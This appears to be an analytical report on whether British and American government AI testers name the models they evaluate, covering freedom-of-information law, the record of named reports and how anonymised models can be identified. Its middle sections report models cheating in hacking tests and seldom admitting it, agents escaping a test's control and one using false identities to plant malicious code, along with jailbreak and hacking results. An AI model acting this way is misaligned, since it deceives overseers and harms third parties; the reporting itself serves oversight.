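| Unequal tests | applies | applies unless testers treated the models alike | applies unless testers treated the models alike |
| Confidentiality | applies until release, and longer for some details | does not apply to the name | does not apply to the name |

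A tester might withhold the name of an open-weight model to protect its chances of early access to the same developer's closed models. Google, for example, publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps its Gemini models closed. A tester could examine Gemma without asking Google, but might still hesitate to embarrass the company if it hoped to see the next Gemini model early. Nothing in the published record shows that a government tester has acted on this motive.

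Confidentiality cannot explain the missing names in AISI's colour-coded results, because all five models were already publicly available. Security might partly explain them, given how easily the testers' attacks worked, but it would not explain why AISI also hid which model did well on chemistry questions. Neither reason explains much in the Network's third exercise, where most of the labels stood for open models. The Network's interest in testing methods is a better explanation, but it explains only why the Network did not need the names.

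### What British law allows

A minister can decline to answer a parliamentary question without citing any law. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, however, anyone can ask a public authority for information it holds, and the authority needs a legal exemption to refuse. The government's web page *AI Security Institute* now lists AISI as part of the Cabinet Office, so a request would go to that department.

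The exemptions are either absolute or qualified. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, explains the difference in *The public interest test*. An authority can simply rely on an absolute exemption, but under a qualified one it must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy is greater than the public interest in disclosure. The public interest here means the good of the public, not public curiosity. The ICO's examples include accountability, good decisions by public bodies and fair commercial competition, all of which could support naming a model.

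Section 43 of the Act is a qualified exemption for trade secrets and for information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests, or would be likely to. The ICO's guidance defines "would" as a chance of more than 50 percent. "Would be likely to" allows a lower chance, but the risk must still be real and significant.

An authority that withholds information as commercially sensitive has to show how releasing that particular information would cause harm. In a case about the sale of a share in Teesside airport, a tribunal gave the example of a widget maker. The company could not keep a deal secret just by pointing out that widgets are a competitive business. It would have to show, for instance, that the documents revealed a cheaper way of making widgets that its competitors did not know.

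The authority also has to ask the company concerned. Derry City Council withheld its airport agreement with Ryanair, arguing that disclosure would hurt the airline, but it had not asked Ryanair. The tribunal refused to speculate about Ryanair's concerns and disregarded the argument. To withhold a model's name under section 43, AISI would normally need evidence of the developer's own concerns, and would then have to assess them itself.

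Information can also lose its sensitivity over time, as bids for a contract often do once someone has won it. An unreleased model's test results might qualify for secrecy in March but not in September. But some information stays sensitive. In one case a tribunal accepted that revealing a company's method of dividing up its resources would be just as damaging years later, and a developer could argue the same about the design of its safeguards.

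Section 41 of the Act exempts information provided in confidence if it meets two conditions. The authority must have obtained the information from someone else, and releasing it must be a breach of confidence for which that person or another could successfully sue. The exemption is absolute, so the usual weighing of public interests does not apply, but a strong enough public interest in disclosure can still defeat the claim for breach of confidence.

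AISI's test scores may not meet the first condition, because AISI produced them itself. According to ICO's *How do you apply section 41?*, information that an authority produces itself is not usually covered. When NHS England refused to release a report based partly on data from other health bodies, the Commissioner found that the exemption did not cover NHS England's own conclusions. An authority can protect its analysis only if releasing it would reveal the confidential material behind it.

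In 2014 the Court of Appeal considered a request for the names of companies that had applied for licences to export goods to Iran. It held that the names could meet the first condition because the government had obtained them from the companies, through their applications. A developer that privately offered AISI an unreleased model might rely on this decision to keep its identity secret. The argument would be much harder to make about a chatbot that AISI had used like any other customer, because the developer would not have told AISI anything in confidence.

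The agreements between AISI and developers are less protected from disclosure than the models. Section 41 does not normally cover them, because tribunals usually treat a contract's terms as something both sides agreed, not as information that one obtained from the other. Technical details in an agreement may qualify, however, and section 43 may still apply.

An authority can also refuse to say whether it holds any information. The ICO gives the example of a council that receives reports about adults at risk of abuse. The council should be able to say whether it holds figures for all such reports, but it might refuse to say whether it holds any reports from a particular charity, because confirming this would reveal that the charity had made one. Ministers have done much the same with AI, saying that AISI has tested more than 30 models but declining to say whether Grok was among them.

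**National security.** Section 24 allows an authority to withhold information when necessary to protect national security. It is a qualified exemption, though a minister's certificate counts as conclusive evidence that it is needed, subject to appeal. Section 23 is absolute and covers information that comes from, or relates to, listed security bodies. AISI is not on the list, but GCHQ is, and GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which works closely with AISI. Results from their joint work could therefore be exempt even if AISI's own results on the same model were not.

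No published ruling appears to address a request for AISI's test results or the names of the models tested. Based on existing cases, AISI would have a good argument for withholding the name of an unreleased model, but a much weaker one for withholding the name of a public product whose developer had fixed the weakness.

### What American law allows

The US Freedom of Information Act protects developers more easily. Its Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that an agency has obtained from a person, if that information is privileged or confidential. For decades, most courts held that information a company had to submit was confidential only if releasing it was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

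The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the federal food stamp programme. A grocers' trade group fought the request. The Court held, by six votes to three, that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information can be confidential without that assurance.

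A developer that shares an unreleased model with CAISI should easily meet this test. It routinely keeps the model's details private, and it can ask for a promise of privacy before sharing them. Unlike section 43 in Britain, Exemption 4 does not require the agency to weigh secrecy against the public interest. Since 2016 the US Freedom of Information Act has required agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure before they rely on most exemptions, but courts have disagreed about how this applies to commercial information after *Argus Leader*.

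But Exemption 4 has the same gap as section 41. It applies to information "obtained from a person", and courts generally do not count an agency's own findings unless they would reveal what a company supplied. CAISI would therefore have difficulty using it to withhold a score for a model that anyone can use. Classified results would be exempt on separate grounds.

A law on cooperative research can give a federal laboratory grounds to withhold test results. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, the laboratory and an outside partner contribute staff, equipment or other resources to a joint project. The law, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), forbids the government to disclose the partner's trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It also lets the laboratory keep the project's own results confidential for up to five years, longer than the commercial life of most AI models,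 if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the partner. Developers often keep their own safeguard tests private, so the results of a CAISI test of the same safeguards could plausibly qualify.

The second protection is optional, and both depend on the kind of agreement. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the 2024 documents with Anthropic and OpenAI memorandums of understanding. They may still be cooperative agreements, because the statute defines those by what the parties contribute, not by what they call the document. The full text of CAISI's agreements does not appear to be public, and neither does any court ruling on a request for its test results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether CAISI has promised developers to keep their names out of its publications or simply chooses to.

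## When do governments name models, and has naming cost them access?

Government testers have named models mainly when the developer was cooperating with them or when the model came from a Chinese company whose cooperation they didn't depend on. The published record shows no clear case of a developer withdrawing because of a named result. AISI didn't get access to one important model in September 2026, but the US government had asked developers to hold back their newest models. The lack of clear cases supports naming less than it seems to, since testers may have named only the results that developers would accept.

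### AISI's named reports

AISI published its first two reports that named the model tested jointly with the American institute. The report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on 19 November 2024 and the one on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, according to AISI's list of posts. Both developers had provided their models before release.

According to Raconteur's summary, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better than other models in biological research, engineering and reasoning, but AISI found several ways to jailbreak it. OpenAI's o1 performed about as well overall as the older GPT-4o, but worse at coding and general reasoning. Neither company got a wholly flattering report, but both kept working with AISI. Raconteur reports that they complained about the lack of common standards between the British and American institutes, not about being named.

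Judging by its list of posts, AISI then went 16 months without publishing another report on one model's dangerous abilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* came out in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

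Anthropic must have supplied Mythos Preview, because the model was not on general release. Shah (2026) noted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the company claimed it was too powerful for that. AISI did not say what terms Anthropic had set, or whether Anthropic had approved the report. But Anthropic had some reason to welcome the official finding that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than any earlier model, because it supported the company's own claims about the model.

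AISI's charts in the April report also name many older models, going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They cover much of the period for which the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, four months earlier, had given hacking scores without naming the models. AISI did not explain the change.

The report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. According to Digital Today, the model averaged 71.4 percent on the hardest puzzles, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview's 68.6 percent. It solved one reverse-engineering puzzle in under 11 minutes; AISI thought the puzzle might take a human expert about 12 hours. It completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, one fewer than in the update AISI published later in May. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out in mid-May that anyone could use GPT-5.5. By then AISI could have run at least some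 of its tests as an ordinary customer, so this report is weaker evidence of OpenAI's consent than the Mythos report is of Anthropic's.

High scores for hacking are alarming, but they also make a model look capable. The results that AISI published in July 2026 were harder for a developer to welcome. AISI had checked how often models cheated in its hacking tests, which it defined as taking a shortcut that was outside the task or against its rules. Some models searched the web for answers, and others attacked systems that were not the target. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for five named models, each with 475 runs:

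| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

All three OpenAI models cheated more often than either Anthropic model. The top and bottom models in the table differ by about 30 runs, which is probably too many to be chance, but repeating the test could easily reorder the models in the middle. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their actions wrong less than half the time.

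The cheating study directly compares two developers, which AISI had avoided doing in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* seven months earlier. AISI attributed the cheating to how each developer trains its models, not to how capable the models are. Anthropic must have cooperated to some extent, because the study included Mythos Preview. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether it agreed to be named.

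Soon afterwards, AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions by the agents that escaped its control during a cyber test. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) attributes 17 of them to agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One Mythos agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to win over a maintainer. Counting the September report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, AISI had published three unwelcome results naming OpenAI's models in ten weeks, and two naming Anthropic's.

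### CAISI's named reports

Since CAISI, the American institute, took on its present role in June 2025, every assessment it is known to have published has been of a Chinese model. The reports also name American models, as baselines.

The first appeared in September 2025 and covered three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, while the American models complied with 8 percent. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

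President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models. Naming them is therefore government policy, and CAISI did not have to weigh DeepSeek's goodwill against the public's interest in the result. The policy also has a commercial and political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates" and to warn against relying on foreign AI. A government can thus name models selectively, where doing so helps its own industry, though this doesn't make the measurements wrong.

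CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST described it as the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had run on its own cloud servers. It judged the model to be close to OpenAI's GPT-5 and about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked those where DeepSeek did badly. It also found that V4 Pro cost less to use on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered a fair match on price and ability.

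With the two joint reports from 2024, this made five reports that named models by early May 2026, while CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The figures may not be directly comparable, since one report can cover several models, but CAISI had clearly published only a small part of its work. Its last report devoted to an American model covered o1, in December 2024.

The next report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that the Chinese company's model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software without an openly malicious framing.

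CAISI could download Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without the company's help. To measure the full abilities of the American models in the comparison, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off. The developers presumably supplied or enabled these versions, because the public ones have those safeguards on. CAISI published the scores under the models' names. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into an attack, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 41, Opus 4.8 38 and GLM-5.2 21. A tester can therefore depend on a developer for special access and still publish a named score, at least when the results favor the developer.

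The safeguard comparison favoured the American companies in a less obvious way. CAISI tested their models as the public would use them, with any filters the developer runs alongside the model. It tested GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights, without whatever protections Z.ai adds to its own service, and acknowledged that results from that service might differ. The comparison is reasonable for judging misuse, since an attacker can also run the model without those protections. It is less useful for judging whether a customer of Z.ai's service would be worse protected than a customer of OpenAI's.

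### The American limits on publication

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. They said the instruction came from officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and would last while the government carried out a new executive order on AI testing. CAISI was still evaluating models internally. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave the same account in July, including that testing had continued.

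White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement, which reported agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and gave the total of 40 evaluations. The agreements are missing from NIST's list of CAISI updates from June, where the newest item is the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation.

The halt was not complete. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI was still working on it well after the reported instruction. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint report on Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

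In the written findings, the institutes named Kimi K3 and the other Chinese model, GLM-5.2, but pooled the American results under phrases such as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". CAISI had given American models separate scores in its report on GLM-5.2 earlier that month. Neither institute explained why this report was different.

Kimi K3 appears to be the last model CAISI publicly assessed. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped. By November the government had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

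The two July reports may have been exceptions to the halt because the AI Action Plan calls for evaluations of Chinese models, but no official seems to have said so. If that is the reason, the June instruction ruled out new reports on American models, but it changed little for readers who wanted them, because CAISI had not published one for 18 months.

The government has also kept its new testing framework secret. The executive order of 2 June asked developers to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. In August five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of the government's policy on access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* noted that the administration had not said what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS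 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but had still not released it.

By then a non-profit called Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies. Hale (2026) reported the lawsuit at the beginning of September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in early November the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework commits the government to keeping developers' names or results confidential.

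The developers do not seem to have asked for the June halt. OpenAI had talks with officials about preserving CAISI's power, Hindustan Times reported, and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI was defending the centre, not necessarily asking for named reports on its own models. Even so, officials in this case restricted publication for their own reasons, so the usual argument that testers stay quiet to keep developers cooperating does not explain it.

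### When names appear

The main named reports differ in how the testers got the model and in how the developer came out of the test:

| Date | Model | Tester | Access | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AISI and US institute | from Anthropic before release | strong abilities, weak safeguards |
| December 2024 | o1 | AISI and US institute | from OpenAI before release | mixed |
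| September 2025 | three DeepSeek models | CAISI | open weights | poor |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | AISI | from Anthropic | very capable |
| spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | AISI | on public release by mid-May | very capable |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | open weights | weaker than claimed, but cheap |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | open weights | mixed |
| July 2026 | five models in the cheating study | AISI | at least one from its developer | poor |
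| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | hosted version, before the weights came out | behind American models |
| summer 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | developers' cyber filters off | poor |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AISI | OpenAI had shared it before release | poor |

Most of these cases fit the rule that testers name a model if its developer is cooperating or if anyone can download it. Kimi K3 doesn't quite fit, because the institutes reported on it four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, and they gave no sign that Moonshot had helped. But they had little access to lose by naming it, since Moonshot was not among the companies known to give either institute early access.

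Cooperation or open weights make naming possible, but testers can still decide against it. The International Network withheld the names of open models in its 2025 exercise on agents, and AISI's incident report named two models but left out five.

Almost all the closed models that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has named come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google gives AISI early access, and the two signed a new research agreement in December 2025, yet no Google model is named in the titles or summaries on AISI's list. Google might have asked for more confidentiality, or AISI might have chosen to write about the models that were best at hacking. The public evidence doesn't make either explanation more likely.

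AISI has also named models more readily when reporting their capabilities or their behaviour in tests than when reporting how easily attackers can jailbreak them. Its list contains no report devoted to the jailbreak resistance of one named closed model. CAISI did publish safeguard results for named American models in July, but it used them as a comparison to show a Chinese model's weaknesses.

### Access since 2024

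AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. When a parliamentary committee raised the worry about access that May, AISI had not yet published any results under a model's name. Developers might still have feared being named later, but any reluctance at that stage did not come from having been named already.

Over the next two years, access grew and named reports became more common. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models for the joint reports of late 2024 and were still in voluntary collaborations with AISI in September 2025. In May 2026, a month after the first report on Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the model, so the first report had evidently not deterred Anthropic. AISI also announced a partnership with Microsoft that May, covering tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

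CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, reported by Nextgov/FCW, came within days of its report naming DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is poor evidence of how naming affects access, though, because the report criticised a Chinese competitor and showed American models ahead, so the three companies had no reason to expect the same treatment.

On 8 July 2026, Narayan told Parliament that AISI was getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek. Two of the three had by then appeared repeatedly in AISI reports that name the models tested. In January, Narayan had declined to say which companies were sharing models. Meta and xAI were not among the three, but AISI had not devoted a named report to either company's models, so naming probably doesn't explain their absence.

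AISI published the cheating study two weeks after that evidence, and the incident report followed. In September, Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

AISI's loss of early access to the successor of Anthropic's model is better explained by a White House request than by AISI's decision to name the earlier model. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The dates alone do fit the access argument, since AISI lost access within about two months of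 naming the earlier model as the source of nearly all the unsanctioned actions in its incident report.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the National Cyber Director's office, which had also been involved in the halt at CAISI. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models abroad, and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. None of them mentioned AISI's publications.

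OpenAI's conduct also counts against the idea of retaliation. Its models had the three highest cheating rates in the July results, and one of them appeared in the incident report. In September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. OpenAI may have agreed to that test before the July results came out, so the test doesn't prove that the company was unconcerned by them. But OpenAI did not end AISI's access, and AISI later published a critical report that named GPT-6 Astra.

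The September episode is still a loss of access, and it shows that a tester can lose a model for reasons unrelated to its publications. If an American official tells a company not to share a model with Britain, having kept that company's name out of its reports would not help AISI keep access.

### Why the record does not settle the question

These cases show that developers will tolerate some named results. But testers chose which results to name, so the cases don't show what would have happened if AISI had named every model it tested. If AISI published names only when it expected no serious objection, developers would have had no reason to withdraw access, and the record would look much the same even if unrestricted naming would have lost AISI much of its access.

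The unflattering results of summer 2026 make this less likely, but they don't rule it out. A developer might accept a report on cheating in an artificial test more easily than a report that its public chatbot can be made to give instructions for a biological weapon within 10 minutes. AISI has never named the model when publishing that second kind of result. The incident report also disclosed a failure of AISI's own test, so AISI would have struggled to justify withholding the names of the models responsible.

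Developers can also respond by reducing access without ending it. They could share a model a week before release instead of a month, refuse to turn off a filter, or answer the testers' questions more slowly. AISI would learn less, but a minister could still truthfully tell Parliament that the company was providing early access. Nothing published so far gives the length or depth of access for each model, so outsiders could not detect such a decline.

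Transformer reported that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI had found. Both companies were willing to tell the public that a government tester had broken their safeguards, but they did so in documents where they controlled the wording and could describe how they had responded. That suggests they care about how and when a weakness becomes public at least as much as about whether they are named.

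A case in which a tester named a closed model against its developer's wishes would be better evidence, but none is on record for either institute. The terms of the access agreements would also help, because they would show whether developers had made anonymity a condition of access.

### The comparison with face recognition

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has been publishing named results from voluntary tests for much longer. It has tested face recognition software in some form since 2000, mostly under the name Face Recognition Vendor Test. Developers pay nothing to take part. They send NIST a working copy of their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs that the developers have not seen. NIST then publishes each algorithm's error rates next to the name of the company that submitted it.

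Developers have kept submitting algorithms to the programme even though NIST names them in its results. In 2019, after almost two decades of testing, NIST published a study of how error rates differed by sex, age and race, covering 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Most of the algorithms made more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, which was unwelcome news for many of the developers. Some companies did stay away, including Amazon, which had not submitted its Rekognition service. Rekognition was then at the centre of a public argument about police use of face recognition.

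Face recognition companies have a strong reason to take part in NIST's tests, because government agencies and other buyers use the results when they choose a product. A small company with an accurate algorithm can use the test to prove itself against much larger competitors. AISI's tests help AI developers less in winning customers, because customers do not generally require a government test result and many of the tests measure dangers that a developer would not advertise. If buyers started asking for AISI's results, developers would have more to lose by refusing to take part.

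AISI also has more reason than NIST to be cautious about naming, because it relies on fewer developers. NIST could lose one of 99 companies and still have a useful picture of the industry. Narayan named three developers that were giving AISI early access to their leading models. Even if any one of them is unlikely to leave, a single departure would cost AISI early access to a large share of the most advanced systems.

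## Can readers work out which models were tested?

Readers can trace one anonymous result in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* to named models with near certainty, because researchers had already published the same finding and named the models. For most other anonymous results, a specialist can narrow the possibilities to a few models but not to one.

### How elimination works

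Readers identify an unnamed model mostly by elimination. They list the models the testers could have used at the time and remove those that conflict with a published detail. If k candidates remain and nothing favours one over another, a guess has a 1/k chance of being right, or 25 percent with four candidates.

The odds change if a clue favours one candidate without ruling out the others. If one of three candidates is twice as likely as each of the other two, it has a 50 percent chance of being the right model instead of 33. The list of candidates may also leave out the right model. A reader who is 80 percent sure that the right model is among four equally likely candidates has a 20 percent chance of picking it.

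Outsiders used this kind of reasoning to narrow down which models were behind the colour-coded results of May 2024. The BBC's Zoe Kleinman doubted that AISI had tested GPT-4o, and the dates support her. AISI ran the tests in April on models that were already public, and OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May.

Even someone who learned the names of all five models would have to match them to the colours. There are 120 ways to do that, and without other clues a guess about any one colour would be right one time in five. Clues are hard to get because AISI kept its science questions private. Developers also withdraw old closed models, so each year outsiders can test fewer of the 2024 candidates.

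### A worked example: Model B in the 2025 agent tests

The International Network revealed more in its July 2025 exercise on AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Model B as a smaller, open-weight model with a built-in ability to use tools. It also says the model's developer officially supports English, French and Hindi, but not the other six languages tested: Farsi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

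Developers usually list the languages they support in a model card, a short document published with the model. The cards of the best-known open-weight families of the time compare with Model B as follows:

| Model | Official support among the nine languages | Fits Model B? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 (Meta) | English, French, Hindi | yes |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | English, French, Hindi | yes |
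| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | includes Farsi and Telugu | no |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (Mistral AI) | includes Farsi, Japanese, Korean and Chinese | no |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | more than 140 languages, not listed one by one | no |

The full list on NVIDIA's copy of the Llama 3.3 card is English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Meta released that model on 6 December 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, so the testers had time to use it. The two models from the Network's previous exercise, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, don't fit either. Mistral listed Chinese, Japanese and Korean as well as French for its model, and Google listed only English for Gemma 2.

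Only Meta's models remain, but there are ten of them: three sizes of Llama 3.1, four of Llama 3.2, one Llama 3.3 and two versions of Llama 4. A random guess among them would be right 10 percent of the time. The word "smaller" rules out few of them, because Seah and colleagues use it in contrast to Model A, a closed model whose size they do not give. A reader might drop the two smallest models as too weak for agent work and the two largest as too big to call small, which would leave six models and a one in six chance of guessing correctly.

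Readers can therefore reasonably infer that Model B was a Llama model, but the evidence doesn't show which one. Even the link to Meta is uncertain, because other companies publish adapted versions of Llama that can inherit its language list, and the table doesn't cover every model the testers could have downloaded.

### When only two candidates remain

Readers don't have to identify the models in the Network's language tests by elimination, because Vij and colleagues name both. They hide only which was Model A and which was Model B, so a blind guess has a 50% chance of being right.

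Official language lists are a poor guide to which model is which, because they don't reliably predict the language a model will answer in. Model B answered in English 35 percent of the time when the testers wrote to it in Farsi, while Model A consistently answered in Farsi, but this doesn't establish that Model B is the model whose developer listed only English. In the later agent tests, a different Model B replied in Hindi in 71 percent of Hindi tasks and in Kiswahili in 74 percent of Kiswahili tasks, although its developer lists Hindi as supported and does not list Kiswahili.

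An experiment would be more reliable than this guess. Both models are open-weight, and the Network put its prompts in a public code repository. Anyone with suitable computers could send the Farsi prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2 and count the English replies, without judging whether any answer was safe. If one model often replied in English and the other almost never did, readers could tell which model the label referred to.

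Published details can also be wrong. Vij and colleagues describe both models as having between 20 and 30 billion parameters, but Mistral Large has 123 billion. If they had withheld the names, a reader who trusted the stated size would have wrongly ruled out Mistral Large.

### Clues from dates and public tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) plotted the models in its trend charts by release date. On a chart 15 centimetres wide that covers three years, one millimetre is about a week, so a reader can measure a point's position and look up which models came out around then. Sometimes several models come out in the same week. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. A point in that week could represent any of these models, though a new record would probably rule out the weaker ones.

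Benchmark scores can narrow the list of candidates further. The AI Security Institute plotted models' resistance to attack against their capability, which it measured with GPQA, a public set of difficult science questions. Developers routinely publish their models' GPQA scores, so a reader can look for a model with a similar score. The match is rarely exact, because scores change with the test settings and several leading models often score within a few points of one another. But a reader who finds the right model can also see from the chart how well it resisted attack.

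Open-weight models are easier to check because an outsider can rerun the whole test. In the hacking part of the agent exercise, the testers used two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68 percent of the Intercode tasks and Model F about 57 percent. The testers gave each model ten attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so repeating both benchmarks in full could take almost 3 billion tokens for each candidate model. A company or a well-funded laboratory could afford that, but few ordinary readers could.

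Identifying a model by its habits may take less testing than identifying it by its scores. In about a third of its attempts, Model F tried to use a tool that did not exist, most often one it called "unknown", compared with only 2 percent of attempts for Model E. A few dozen runs might be enough to recognise a habit this unusual. Seah and colleagues also report that Model F ran with a "top_p" of 0.95 and a "top_k" of 64, two settings that limit how varied its output can be. Developers often recommend particular values for their own models, so a specialist would look for a model card with that combination.

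However, a reader who tried to tell the two models apart by the effect of temperature, the setting for randomness, could easily confuse them. Seah and colleagues name Model F as the sensitive one in their key findings and in a summary on AISI's website. But in their detailed analysis, the sensitive one is Model E. Its average score on Intercode fell by about 39 percent between the lowest temperature and the highest, while Model F changed little. The detailed version is probably correct, since it includes the measurements. If the models' real names had been used, someone who knew the models might have caught the mistake before publication.

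A letter may not refer to the same model throughout the document. Japan's institute warned in its section that its Models A, B and C might not be the same as those in the main text.

### A paper that gives the names

AISI's chapter on political persuasion draws on *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Five of the paper's ten authors worked at AISI. Almost 77,000 British adults took part in the experiments, and most of them discussed political issues with an AI model set up to change their minds. The researchers then checked how many of the models' factual claims were accurate.

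Models persuaded people best when researchers told them to use plenty of facts, but this instruction also made their claims less accurate. In a chart caption, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that accuracy fell most in the two most persuasive models, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o, compared with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Five months later, AISI used nearly the same caption in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but called the two persuasive models "Models A and C" and the August 2024 GPT-4o "Model B".

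Model B in that chart is therefore almost certainly the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models A and C are GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, although the caption doesn't show which is which. All three come from OpenAI. In the study, 62 percent of the March 2025 version's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent when it was given other instructions.

The names had been public since July, so using letters in their place gave OpenAI no real protection. It did make the result harder to use, because readers of AISI's chart could not tell that two of the three models were versions of GPT-4o. Overall, the March 2025 version made accurate claims about 12.5 percentage points less often than the August 2024 version.

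### Who can do this, and who pays for a wrong guess

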